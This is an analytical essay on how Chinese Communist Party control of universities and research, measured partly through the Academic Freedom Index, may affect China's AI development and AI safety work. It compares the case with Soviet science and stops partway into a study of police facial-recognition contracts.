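# Political and academic freedom in China and what they imply for its AI research and AI safety work

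## Academic and political freedom in China: rules, institutions and measures

China is one of the two largest producers of research on artificial intelligence (AI), and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has governed it alone since 1949. People who forecast Chinese AI disagree about how much party rule affects this research. Some hold that a state which punishes departures from its official narrative (the account of events, history or policy that the party treats as binding) cannot lead a field that depends on open criticism. They add that nobody under such a state can do independent AI safety research, meaning work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Others reply that the party mostly leaves technical research alone, or speeds it up with money and direction. Much of this disagreement depends on what the restrictions are, whom they bind and how well anyone has measured them.

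### Two kinds of freedom

Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to choose questions, teach, publish and exchange ideas without political interference, in universities that govern themselves. The reference text is a 1997 UNESCO recommendation, which treats university autonomy as a precondition for these freedoms. *Between a rock and a hard place* (2022), an article on Chinese universities by UK-based sociologists, points out that China endorsed the recommendation.

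Political freedom is the freedom of citizens to criticise, organise against and replace those who govern them. *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025), a yearly rating by the American research organisation Freedom House, gives China 9 points out of 100, with 11 out of 60 for civil liberties and minus 2 out of 40 for political rights. The political rights score can fall below zero because Freedom House deducts points where a government deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a territory. China has legal parties besides the CCP, but they must accept its leadership, and *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) lists no institutional route by which an opposition could win power.

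A country can restrict political freedom and academic freedom to different degrees. *Finland Flourishes As Freedom Flounders In The ‘Land Of The Free’* (2026), a round-up of Freedom House's scores for 2025, lists the United States and South Africa at 81 points each. For the same year, *Academic Freedom Index – 2026 Update* (Kinzelbach, Lindberg, Lott and colleagues, 2026) places South Africa in the top 30 per cent of countries for academic freedom and the United States in the bottom 40 per cent.

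Academic freedom grew in China in the 1990s even though citizens lacked political freedom and gained no power to replace their rulers. Kinzelbach, Lindberg, Pelke and colleagues write in *Academic Freedom Index – 2023 Update* (2023) that the CCP tolerated no rival but gave universities some autonomy because it wanted them to compete with the best in the world. Katja Drinhausen writes in *Academic Freedom* (2025), an entry in the Decoding China dictionary, that scholars returned from abroad with new work on law, journalism and feminism, and that economists debated the role of the state.

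### How the party governs a university

A Chinese public university has two chains of command. The president, usually someone with a strong academic record, manages teaching and research. A party secretary and a party committee work alongside the president, and the committee has final authority. Articles 39 to 43 of the Higher Education Law, which dates from 1998 and was revised in 2018, set out this arrangement. Under Article 39, the committee chooses the heads of the university's internal departments and decides its organisational structure and basic management rules. Universities also have an academic committee and an assembly of faculty representatives, but both work within a system that the party committee controls.

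Under the same law, the state guarantees freedom in scientific research. A Humboldt University article, which Ground News summarised under the title *In China, Freedom of Science Is Under Pressure* (2025), contrasts this guarantee with scholars' experience, including publishers' refusal to accept work on sensitive topics.

In 2017 the CCP created a new organ in universities to oversee the ideological education and management of teachers, and in 2021 it added the requirement to its regulations for party organisations in higher education. Universities check the political conduct of candidates for posts and promotion as well as their academic record. Written rules require this check but mostly don't set the standard for passing it, so one hiring panel can treat it as a formality while another treats an old social-media post as disqualifying.

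The State Council, China's cabinet, set up a National Textbook Committee in 2017. In 2019 the Ministry of Education issued rules that require political review of university textbooks and make each university's party committee responsible for it. The review matters most in subjects with political content, such as economics. Some universities have also changed their charters, which are public. Drinhausen notes that Fudan University in Shanghai deleted a commitment to "freedom of thought" from its charter in 2019 and joined other universities whose charters pledge loyalty to the CCP.

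Document No. 9 has a different status. In April 2013 the General Office of the CCP's Central Committee circulated a communiqué on the "ideological sphere" to officials. It is written, but it is an internal party directive and not a law, and the public knows the text only because someone leaked it. Its authors listed seven currents of thought for officials to resist:

- constitutional democracy on the Western model, with competing parties, separated powers and independent courts;
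- "universal values", the idea that Western standards of freedom and human rights hold everywhere;
- civil society, in the sense of organised groups outside party control;
- neoliberal economics, including calls for full privatisation;
- the Western idea of journalism, with a press that answers to nobody in government;
- "historical nihilism", the party's name for accounts of its past that contradict its own;
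- doubts about the policy of reform and opening, or about whether the Chinese system is still socialist.

The communiqué warned about "mistaken views and ideas" in public lectures, seminars and university classrooms. Lecturers seem to have received a separate list by word of mouth. In May 2013 Zhang Xuezhong, who taught at the East China University of Political Science and Law, posted seven subjects that he said the authorities had told teachers not to discuss: universal values, press freedom, civil society, civil rights, the party's historical mistakes, the privileged capitalist class and judicial independence. This list partly overlaps with the communiqué's, and people often confuse the two.

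Neither list mentions algorithms, chips or mathematics, but some items bear on the study of how to govern AI. For example, a legal scholar needs the concept of an independent judiciary to ask whether a court could halt a state surveillance system.

The use of student informants is largely a matter of practice, and no national statute sets out what they should report or what should happen as a result. Universities recruit students as "information officers" to report on classes. Officially they give feedback on the quality of teaching, but some also pass on political remarks. A lecturer who does not know who is listening, or what will count as an offence, has reason to avoid even remarks that might be allowed. This is self-censorship, which means avoiding a topic or conclusion for fear of punishment, without being ordered to. The punishments range from a reprimand to dismissal and, in some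 cases, criminal charges.

Funding influences research more by drawing academics to favoured topics than by forbidding others. China's leaders expect research to serve national strategic goals and produce breakthroughs in key areas, and they fund natural science, technology and engineering generously. They ask social scientists to help build an "academic discourse system with Chinese characteristics" that displays the strengths of the political system. The money is also concentrated in selected universities. Project 211, which began in 1995, covered just over a hundred universities, and Project 985, which began in 1998, eventually covered 39. Nine of those 39 formed the elite C9 League in 2009.

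Every government with a research budget sets priorities, so funding alone is weak evidence of political control. *Between a rock and a hard place* attributes the loss of autonomy in Chinese universities not only to party control but also to managerialism (the running of universities by rankings, metrics and competition for income), and includes examples of managerialism from Britain. It also finds that competition for international standing can open some room for free inquiry, though mostly for people who already hold privileged positions at prestigious institutions. Much of China's academic AI research takes place at such institutions.

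### How the Academic Freedom Index works

The usual measure for comparing academic freedom across countries is the Academic Freedom Index (AFI), which scores 179 countries and territories from 0 to 1 each year. Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg produce it with V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that collects data on democracy.

The work starts with a questionnaire. For the 2026 edition the project drew on 2,357 experts around the world, typically more than five for each country and year. They rate five indicators on a scale from 0 to 4:

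- freedom to research and teach;
- freedom of academic exchange and dissemination;
- the institutional autonomy of universities;
- campus integrity, meaning the absence of surveillance and security infringements on campus and on online learning platforms;
- freedom of academic and cultural expression.

Experts disagree, partly about the facts and partly about what a "2" means. A plain average would mix these up, so V-Dem uses an item response model, a statistical tool that also has a long history in school testing. The model treats the true level of an indicator in a given country and year as an unknown number, z. Each expert r has a reliability, β, and a personal set of cut-off points, γ, that separate one grade from the next. The probability that the expert gives grade k is then

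P(grade = k) = Φ(γ_k − βz) − Φ(γ_(k−1) − βz)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A strict expert has high cut-offs and gives a 3 only where z is high. Once the model has estimated that strictness, it no longer mistakes a low grade from this person for a bad situation in the country. An expert whose grades bear little relation to those of colleagues gets a low β, and those grades move the estimate less.

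The model can tell strict experts from generous ones only if several experts have rated the same cases. According to the Academic Freedom Index website, some experts therefore code more than one country, and all of them rate the same invented cases, which V-Dem calls anchoring vignettes. A second model, a Bayesian factor analysis, then combines the five indicators into one score.

Each country's score is a best estimate with an uncertainty interval. If two countries' intervals overlap, nobody can say with confidence which is freer. Kinzelbach and colleagues count a drop in a country's score as a real decline only if it is at least 0.1 and the intervals for the two years do not overlap. They re-estimate the whole series every year with new experts and revised ratings, so scores from different editions are not strictly comparable.

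### The scores for China and the United States

The 2026 update by Kinzelbach and colleagues charts the country scores without printing the numbers. China ranks 170th of 179 for 2025, counting from the top of the chart, between Egypt and Saudi Arabia. It ranked 169th in the edition for 2022, counted the same way.

The figures for China's score come from older editions of the index. The website Chinascope quotes a score of 0.082 from an early edition. *Academic Freedom and Innovation* (2023), a comparison of 25 countries with strong science bases, reports that China's score fell by 0.12 between 2011 and 2021. Together these figures suggest that the score fell from near 0.2 around 2012 to below 0.1 by about 2020, though this is a rough estimate because they come from different data releases. China's score for 2025 is probably below 0.16, because India ranks 14 places above China and, according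 to The Wire, scored 0.16 a year earlier.

Academic freedom in China began to decline before Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012. In the 2023 update, Kinzelbach and colleagues find that institutional autonomy dropped first and that all five indicators worsened faster from about 2010. Xi's government then tightened control further, when academic freedom was already low. The Academic Freedom Index edition for 2022 lists China among the countries with a significant ten-year decline, but the 2025 edition, which compares 2024 with 2014, does not. This is probably because China had already lost most of its score and had little room to lose another 0.1.

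The United States has moved much further in less time. Erasmus Magazine's *Academic Freedom Index* (2026) reports that its score was 0.40 in 2025, after a fall of as much as 50 per cent, and the 2026 chart places it 117th. T-invariant's *Academic Freedom is Eroding Even in Democracies* (2025) had already listed the United States among the countries whose scores dropped significantly between 2014 and 2024. According to the Volkswagen Foundation, which helps fund the index, institutional autonomy fell from 3.3 in 2019 to 2.4 in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. Kinzelbach and colleagues attribute the early part of the fall to state governments and the latest part to the second Trump administration, which froze or ended thousands of research grants and tied federal money to demands on universities.

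American scholars still have much more freedom than Chinese ones on the Academic Freedom Index (AFI), but the US score has fallen by as much as half since around 2020. Anyone who uses the AFI to argue that freedom gives the United States a lead in AI has to account for that decline. If academic freedom affects research mainly through training, habits and institutions that take decades to build, the effect of the decline will not show for some time.

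### What a national score leaves out

The AFI gives each country a single score, but the dispute about Chinese AI is largely about differences within China. Drinhausen describes much tighter political limits on the social sciences than on the natural sciences. She also writes that China often allows more freedom than other countries where its leadership wants scientific progress, citing large datasets, public money and light limits on stem cell research. A historian of the Cultural Revolution and an engineer who designs training algorithms may have very different working lives, even on the same campus under the same party committee. AI research falls on both sides of this divide, since it includes the mathematics of training and the study of model outputs about Taiwan.

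Figures in the 2026 update give some support to the opposite view, that no discipline is fully protected from political control. Across 179 countries, institutional autonomy and the freedom to research and teach correlate at 0.91. If that relationship is causal, a university whose leaders answer to a party committee offers weak protection to anyone in it, including engineers, once their work becomes politically awkward. The correlation is not conclusive, because both indicators are national averages based on expert ratings, and a government that wants control has reasons to restrict both together.

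The index has other gaps. It does not count ordinary crime as interference with academic life, so Nigeria scores well above the Netherlands although gangs have repeatedly abducted Nigerian students and staff. Comparisons across eras can also look strange. Erasmus Magazine notes that the United States' 2025 score of 0.40 would put it below the Netherlands during the Second World War. Hong Kong, where Beijing's National Security Law of 2020 put heavy pressure on universities, has its own entry, so its decline does not appear in China's score.

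### Who does AI research in China

Universities are only one part of Chinese AI research. Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities are among the best known. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body with its own institutes and university, can be grouped with them. The rules on party committees, staff and textbooks apply most fully to these institutions.

State-backed laboratories are newer institutions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen dates from the same year, and Shanghai AI Laboratory from 2020. They have party organisations, and the ministries and cities that fund them strongly influence what they work on. They do little teaching, so rules about classrooms and textbooks matter less there than the funders' priorities.

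Private firms build most of the Chinese models known abroad. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are large internet companies with AI divisions, while DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Company law requires firms to accommodate party branches, and the large ones have them, but the Higher Education Law does not give party committees authority over what a firm's engineers study. Other rules govern the content that firms' public AI services may produce, their data and their exports. The AFI measures the academic sector, so China's rank near the bottom is not direct evidence about conditions inside these companies.

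People and ideas often move between the three settings. Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, spun out of a Tsinghua research group in 2019. Companies like it hire most of their researchers from the universities where the party's rules are strictest.

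## The case that political control holds back Chinese AI

Most engineers at Chinese AI companies studied at universities where a party committee has the final say. People who think political control holds back Chinese AI argue that these engineers learn to be cautious there and remain cautious in work that has nothing to do with politics.

The view that political control holds back Chinese AI spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Yuan (2023) wrote in the New York Times article *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT* that China had once been close to challenging American dominance in AI but had fallen far behind. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would keep Chinese language models from approaching ChatGPT's level. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* contrasts this prediction with the success of R1, which DeepSeek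 released in January 2025. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026), Xu now accepts that a party-state can mobilise enough resources to produce a DeepSeek, but argues that leadership takes a series of disruptive innovations that build on one another.

### The argument in four steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Discoveries in AI come from people who contradict what most of their field believes.
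2. A state that punishes dissent in politics teaches people to be cautious in general.
3. Cautious researchers work on problems that somebody else has already shown to be solvable.
4. China can therefore catch up with the leading country in AI, but it cannot lead.

The history of AI gives the first premise some support. For long periods before 2012, most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, but the small group who kept working on them turned out to be right. Ozturk applies a similar idea to whole economies in *Creative destruction or destructive consolidation*. He draws on the work of Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, to argue that innovation needs free inquiry, and uses China as one of his cases.

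Some of the best evidence for the third premise comes from inside the Chinese industry. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, told a Beijing summit in January 2026 that Chinese researchers still prefer safer problems, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). His example was pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Pretraining is hard, but others have shown that it works, so Chinese teams are confident they can master each new version within months. Few people want to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. EyeShenzhen (2026) reported that Yao also named OpenAI as the most likely source of the next paradigm.

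However, Yao blamed the economy, the business environment and culture for this caution, and did not mention politics. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, pointed to a lack of computing power. He estimated that American companies have 10 to 100 times as much and spend a lot of it on next-generation research, while his team needs most of its own to serve customers. Huang Ping, a policy scholar in Shenzhen whose essay appears in translation in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, thinks China is weak at going "from 0 to 1" and strong at going "from 1 to 10" because its scholarly tradition values useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake. Speakers at a public event in Beijing have good reason not to blame the party, so their silence on politics doesn't show that politics plays no part. But Yao, Lin and Huang agree on the pattern and offer at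 least three explanations for it that don't involve political fear.

*Democracy, Technology, and Growth* (Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi, 2007), a cross-country study, found that political rights help growth in an economy's advanced sectors but make no difference or do harm in sectors far from the technological frontier. This fits the idea that an autocracy can catch up but not lead. The paper's explanation is that democracies protect established firms less, so new firms can enter more easily, and entry matters most near the frontier. But a country could in principle open its markets to new AI companies without allowing any political dissent.

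### The "captive mind"

*China's AI Paradox*, an essay in The Daily Economy, gives the fullest defence of the second premise. The Daily Economy is published by the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market organisation. The essay borrows the phrase "captive mind" from the Polish writer Czesław Miłosz, who used it in 1953 to describe intellectuals who adapted to Stalinism. The essay argues that researchers who learn to fear political mistakes can still optimise an algorithm, but over time they censor themselves automatically, and the habit carries over into their technical work.

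This argument has to explain why China has done so well in AI, and The Daily Economy gives several reasons. After Mao's death the party allowed what the essay calls "segmented freedom", with autonomy in science and engineering and obedience everywhere else. Tens of thousands of students went abroad, mostly to the United States, and some brought back the habits of free research. Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in Beijing in 1998, gave them an unusually independent place to work, and its alumni went on to lead AI efforts at Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The essay calls this "borrowed freedom". It adds that resentment over the "century of humiliation", the party's name for the period of foreign domination before 1949, motivates scientists in place of personal freedom, and that the state's demand for surveillance created both data and customers.

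The essay argues that borrowed freedom can last for decades but has limits. It says these limits began to show in 2017 and lists three advances that came from elsewhere: transformers (the design behind today's language models), diffusion models (which generate images) and deep reinforcement learning.

That list omits residual networks, which Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia invented in 2015. They let engineers train much deeper neural networks, and transformers use the same technique. Researchers in Beijing therefore made one of the basic discoveries of modern AI under party rule. The discovery also fits the idea of borrowed freedom fairly well, because the laboratory belonged to an American company and He moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in the United States soon afterwards.

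### Four ways that control could slow research

The step from political fear to weaker research could work through four mechanisms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Self-censorship is the most direct way political control could hold back Chinese AI. ChinaFile reports that when Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie in 2023, a Chinese AI developer suspected it might soon be suspended because its answers were so hard to moderate thoroughly enough to satisfy the authorities. A company in that position has an incentive to block more than the rules require and to avoid features whose output it can't predict. A university researcher might similarly decide not to test how often a police face-recognition system picks out the wrong person. Self-censorship is hard to measure because nobody can count the studies that people never started.

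Political control also restricts access to information. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes censorship as a tax on information. In 2013 Peking University charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the domestic internet and $14.50 for the whole web. Local governments hold data that would help developers of self-driving cars, speech recognition and robots, but officials gain nothing by sharing it and fear that doing so could get them into trouble. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) explains that Chinese rules in effect make developers of language models exclude politically sensitive material from training data.

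Promoting people for loyalty puts the wrong people in charge of money and appointments. If a party committee picks the head of an AI department for political reliability, that person may give computing time to politically safe projects and trusted colleagues. Karpa and colleagues cite the political scientist Elizabeth Perry, who found that Chinese universities often allocate resources on political rather than scientific grounds. She studied universities in general, so her finding doesn't show how common this is in AI, where weak results are easier to spot than in history or law.

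Finally, China loses researchers who would rather work abroad. Guo and Xu note that Chinese researchers make up a significant share of leading American AI teams, and that major international awards almost never go to breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions. The South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown* treats this loss as a bigger problem than censorship. Political control may be part of why people leave, but they also leave for pay, better computers and stronger colleagues. Yao moved in the other direction, from OpenAI to Tencent.

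### Free speech as an American advantage

Greg Lukianoff, who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argue in the institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* that AI is a tool for discovering knowledge and that knowledge grows when rival models and their makers can criticise one another. They credit two American laws with part of the country's lead. The First Amendment protects speech from the government, and Section 230 shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. They cite figures showing that 19 of the 25 largest digital technology companies are American and that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

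Lukianoff and Thierer build on an essay by Cameron Berg, who runs a non-profit that studies AI cognition. According to an excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint — Digital freedom* (2026), Berg argues that the Great Firewall worked by controlling channels such as websites and search engines, whereas a chatbot can subvert the party line in a private conversation. Lukianoff and Thierer add that training a model to evade forbidden subjects makes it less trustworthy on other subjects too, so if they are right, the party has to choose between a politically safe model and a good one.

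The investment figures are weak evidence for Lukianoff and Thierer's explanation. They leave out public money, which matters more in China, and they reflect American capital markets and the size of American technology companies. Free speech alone isn't enough to make a country strong in AI. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama ranked six AI powers by how well their policies protect free expression in AI, and China came last, behind Brazil and India, neither of which rivals China in AI. Lukianoff and Thierer are also arguing against a wave of AI bills in American states, so they have a domestic reason to stress the harms of regulating speech.

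### A model with two opposing effects

Karpa and colleagues, economists then at the University of Bremen, make the most careful version of the argument, and they don't conclude that China must lose. Their model has three actors: an authoritarian government, the public and high-tech firms. The government stays in power by using repression, censorship, surveillance and public spending to make revolt less likely. Censorship and surveillance also affect innovation, in opposite directions.

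Censorship makes information harder to get, and surveillance makes people less creative by reducing their motivation. The economists explain the second effect with an analogy from psychology, a maze with one entrance and many exits. People who expect a reward or an inspection take the shortest way out, while people who enjoy the maze explore it and sometimes find a better route. In laboratory experiments, surveillance reduced motivation when people believed that the observer wanted to control them, and increased it when they believed that the observer wanted to help.

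Political control also helps Chinese AI by supplying data. The government can share large surveillance datasets with firms, which can use them to train better systems. Those systems then improve censorship and surveillance, which produce more data. Law (2026) reports in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that powerful AI systems now do some of this censorship.

The model is a diagram of positive and negative links with no equations. It shows the direction of each effect but not its size, so it can't show which effect is stronger. The economists instead predict that the United States will keep its lead if the next advances depend on new ideas, and that China may take the lead if they depend on large datasets.

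They use Nature Index data from 2015 to 2019. They measure quality by the number of applied AI papers in selected leading journals, and quantity by the total number of AI publications.

| Measure, 2015–2019 | American institutions in the top 20 | Chinese institutions in the top 20 | Highest-placed Chinese institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in selected journals | 14 | 1 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 7th |
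| All AI publications | 4 | 13 | Tsinghua University, 1st |

The theory predicts this gap, but many other things could produce it. American universities were richer and had been strong for longer. The quality measure also suits AI poorly, since computer scientists publish much of their best AI work at conferences rather than in journals like *Nature*. Karpa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had comprehensively tested their hypothesis about surveillance and research quality.

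The data advantage looks smaller now than it did in 2021. Language models learn mainly from text and code, so footage from street cameras helps them little. Guo and Xu argue that censorship and bureaucratic barriers also make Chinese data worse and harder to share.

### "Cannot lead" and "pays a cost"

The argument depends most on its second premise, that political fear also makes people cautious in their research. If it doesn't, an engineer who avoids talking about Taiwan can still propose a strange new architecture, and the conclusion does not follow. The Daily Economy asserts that caution spreads in this way but offers no measurements. The psychology experiments help a little, although they observed people for a few hours in a laboratory, not over a career. The surveys that Karpa and colleagues cite also complicate the argument, because most Chinese respondents did not object to digital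 surveillance, and the harm to motivation depends on whether people see it as control. A better test would compare researchers' output before and after a restriction.

Even if caution does spread, it supports only the claim that political control makes Chinese AI research less creative. People who argue that it spreads often draw the stronger conclusion that China cannot lead, but a country can lose some creativity and still lead if it has enough engineers, electricity and money to make up for it. If Chinese laboratories produced several new paradigms in a row, the stronger claim would be false, but the weaker one could still be true, since a freer China might have produced more. The evidence fits the weaker claim better. Much of Guo and Xu's case for the stronger one rests on scarce chips and weak consumer demand, and the chip shortage comes partly from American export controls rather than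 Chinese politics.

Defenders of the stronger claim can still argue that the freedom that helps China catch up won't last. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the party uses technology to drive growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens ideological control when it feels strong. If this pattern continues, Chinese researchers could lose room to experiment just as they reach the frontier.

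### What the view predicts about AI safety

Safety researchers often have to report that a system is dangerous when powerful people want to use it. If the argument is right, political control would therefore hold back safety work more than model building. Chinese researchers would do well on problems that the state also wants solved, such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. They would do much less work on harm that the state itself might cause, and little independent research, meaning research whose questions, findings and publication need no approval from the government or the developer under study. The Daily Economy says that AI ethics and philosophy of mind already struggle under ideological control, though it names no cases.

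Censorship could harm the government too. Karpa and colleagues point out that heavy censorship leaves a central government dependent on what its officials choose to tell it. A laboratory or city that had invested heavily in an AI system could hide a dangerous fault, and there might be no outside critic to expose it.

The pressure can also affect discussions abroad. R Street Institute's *The Free Speech Stakes in the Global AI Race* describes how Zambia called off RightsCon, a large conference on technology and human rights, days before it was due to open in May 2026. The organisers said Chinese diplomats had pressed the Zambian government because Taiwanese participants planned to attend.

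The strong version of this view implies that China will have almost no independent safety research, while the weak version implies only that it will have less and that researchers will avoid certain subjects. If Chinese researchers have published serious faults in leading Chinese models under their own names and kept their jobs, that would count heavily against the strong version.

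## The case that AI research is left free enough, or gains from the state

Some people who reject the "captive mind" argument think the party censors a short list of political subjects and leaves engineers alone, so political fear never reaches their technical work. Others think the state speeds up AI development by buying AI systems and giving data to the firms that make them.

### A short list of forbidden subjects

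The view that censors spare technical work came up in a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. A user named DMMF asked whether China would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) if Western laboratories stopped, and doubted it, partly because powerful AI could cause trouble for the party. Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, agreed and added that China might be a better steward of global safety than the United States, at least in AI development.

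Another participant replied by asking whether somebody in China could write on a Chinese forum that the United States might be the better steward, and have an honest discussion about it without fear. They also asked where in China people publicly debate how the party uses AI, for example whether it should stop collecting biometric data from Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the north-west.

Miller said he was no expert on China but had taught online for a Chinese university and run discussion forums there. In his experience, people in China feel much freer to give their views than Westerners think. He described "a short list of censored topics", mainly Uyghurs, Tibet, Taiwan, and criticism of the party or Xi Jinping. He was willing to bet that people could freely discuss catastrophic risks from AI, the geopolitics of AI, and alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals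 people intend). He gave the example of Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor in Beijing who often speaks on Chinese campuses even though he criticises some government technology policies. Miller also said he had less trouble teaching behaviour genetics, intelligence research and sex research at a Chinese university than at an American one.

By Miller's own list of forbidden subjects, the answer to the thought experiment is no. A post that praised American stewardship over China's would criticise the party, and a post about Uyghurs' biometric data would touch two of the subjects on the list. He and his critic therefore agree about most of the facts, but disagree about how much people can discuss AI risk without touching a forbidden subject. A paper on why a language model deceives its users doesn't touch one, but a public argument about whether the government should switch off one of its own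 systems does.

Kai-Fu Lee is a weak example because he is rich and famous, so his freedom is little evidence of a junior lecturer's. His freedom also has limits. In February 2013 he told his followers that China's two main microblogging services had silenced him for three days, after he criticised a state-run search engine. Miller's comparison with American universities is more useful. The subjects he found easy to teach in China are controversial in the United States but don't threaten the party, and he expects the party to treat AI risk the same way.

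A participant who had spent almost a decade in China gave very little weight to official concern about AI safety. They thought the government could easily sound cautious because it was far behind, and would promise a Chinese-led future full of AGI if it got closer. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is kinder to the scientists. It accepts that some of them, especially those who took up the subject recently, may want to look like far-sighted members of a global elite, but considers it unlikely that they are speaking mainly to a foreign audience. Chinese scientists also publish technical work on safety. A comment on the forum post *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI?* cites a count of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI.

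Miller seems to be right that Chinese researchers can discuss AI risk in technical terms. But they can do so only while their subject stays off the short list of forbidden topics, and the party can add to that list whenever it likes.

### How Soviet science fared

The Soviet Union under Stalin was far more repressive than China is today, and its treatment of science varied greatly by field.

Soviet physics and mathematics flourished. Andrei Kolmogorov put probability theory on its modern foundations in 1933, and Pavel Cherenkov, Lev Landau and Pyotr Kapitsa did work in the 1930s and early 1940s that later won them Nobel prizes. But physicists were not safe, and in 1938 the secret police shot Matvei Bronstein, a pioneer of quantum gravity, and arrested Landau, whom they held for a year. After the war, party philosophers attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", and officials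 prepared a conference for March 1949 to condemn both theories.

The planned 1949 conference against relativity and quantum mechanics never took place. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway recounts a story about Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project. Kurchatov supposedly told Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project for Stalin, that giving up the two theories would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin then told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, because the authorities could always shoot them later. The story is second-hand, but the timing fits, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

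Genetics had no such protection. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko claimed that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings, and he promised much better harvests within a few years. Geneticists could offer only slow breeding programmes. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited himself. Universities dismissed geneticists and dropped genetics from their courses. Lysenko kept much of his power until Nikita Khrushchev fell in 1964, so Soviet biology missed most of the first decade after the discovery of DNA's structure. Some geneticists found shelter at Kurchatov's nuclear institute, which opened a department of radiobiology in 1958.

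Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, recovered much faster. From 1950 Soviet journalists and philosophers mocked it as a capitalist fantasy, and in 1954 a standard philosophical dictionary called it a reactionary pseudoscience. Soviet engineers were building computers for the military throughout this campaign. Slava Gerovitch describes in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002) how scientists with links to military computing defended the field in a leading philosophy journal in 1955, two years after Stalin's death. The Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics in 1959, and the party's 1961 programme promised to use it throughout the economy.

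Soviet computing fell behind even though the party supported it. Ministries resisted plans for a national computer network, and in the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of developing its own designs further. Party support alone is therefore not enough reason to expect China to lead in AI.

### Which Soviet field AI resembles

Failures would show more clearly in physics than in genetics, which helps explain why physics survived and genetics did not. Usefulness alone doesn't explain it, because a country with frequent famines badly needed genetics. Whether a bomb explodes is obvious whatever officials claim, but a harvest depends on weather, soil and seed, so a failed theory is harder to detect. Lysenko also collected much of his evidence through questionnaires to farms whose managers had good reason to report success.

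Whether somebody offered the party an attractive alternative also mattered. Lysenko offered a rival theory that suited Marxist ideas about the power of the environment and promised quick results. The philosophers who attacked quantum mechanics could not offer another way to build a bomb. The critics of cybernetics objected mainly to its claims about society and the mind, on which the party considered itself the authority, and had few objections to the computers.

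Building AI models is most like physics, because the state wants the results and outsiders can check them. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and test them, and a weak model can't pass for a strong one for long. There is also no party-approved theory of machine learning that an ambitious researcher could promote, as Lysenko did in Soviet biology.

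Research on AI's effects on society is closer to cybernetics in the early 1950s, when the party wanted the machines but reserved for itself the right to explain society.

AI safety research falls between physics and genetics. If a researcher gets a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon, anyone with the model can repeat the test. Nobody can similarly test whether people will lose control of far more powerful future systems, so officials can choose the experts they prefer, as they did with crops. Chinese safety researchers don't face the geneticists' other problem, because no party doctrine holds that advanced AI is safe. They would be in a much worse position if the leadership staked its prestige on a particular system and they had to say it was dangerous.

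China's own history is also a reason not to rely too much on the example of Soviet physics. Chinese universities taught Lysenko's doctrine in the early 1950s, until a 1956 symposium in Qingdao allowed genetics again. During the Cultural Revolution, radicals attacked Einstein's theory of relativity although China had tested an atomic bomb in 1964. The party now treats scientific progress as one of its main achievements, so a similar attack on machine learning looks very unlikely. Still, Chinese engineers' freedom depends on the leadership's policy, and no independent court or parliament could protect it if that policy changed.

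### How police contracts could speed up AI

The best evidence that the Chinese state speeds up AI comes from research on facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether repression and AI innovation reinforce each other. According to MIT News, it found a cycle in which AI helps to quell dissent and demand for the technology raises the country's capacity to innovate.

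The economists combined three sets of records. The first was news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The second was a finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, from which they picked out those that went to 7,837 facial recognition firms. About 14 per cent of these firms won at least one contract from the police or another public security agency. The third was the government registrations that Chinese firms must file for new software. The economists used these to count each firm's products, and trained a neural network to sort the products into government, commercial and general software.

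#### Unrest and police purchases

The first link in the cycle runs from unrest to police purchases. The economists estimated this equation for each prefecture i (an administrative area below the province) and each quarter t:

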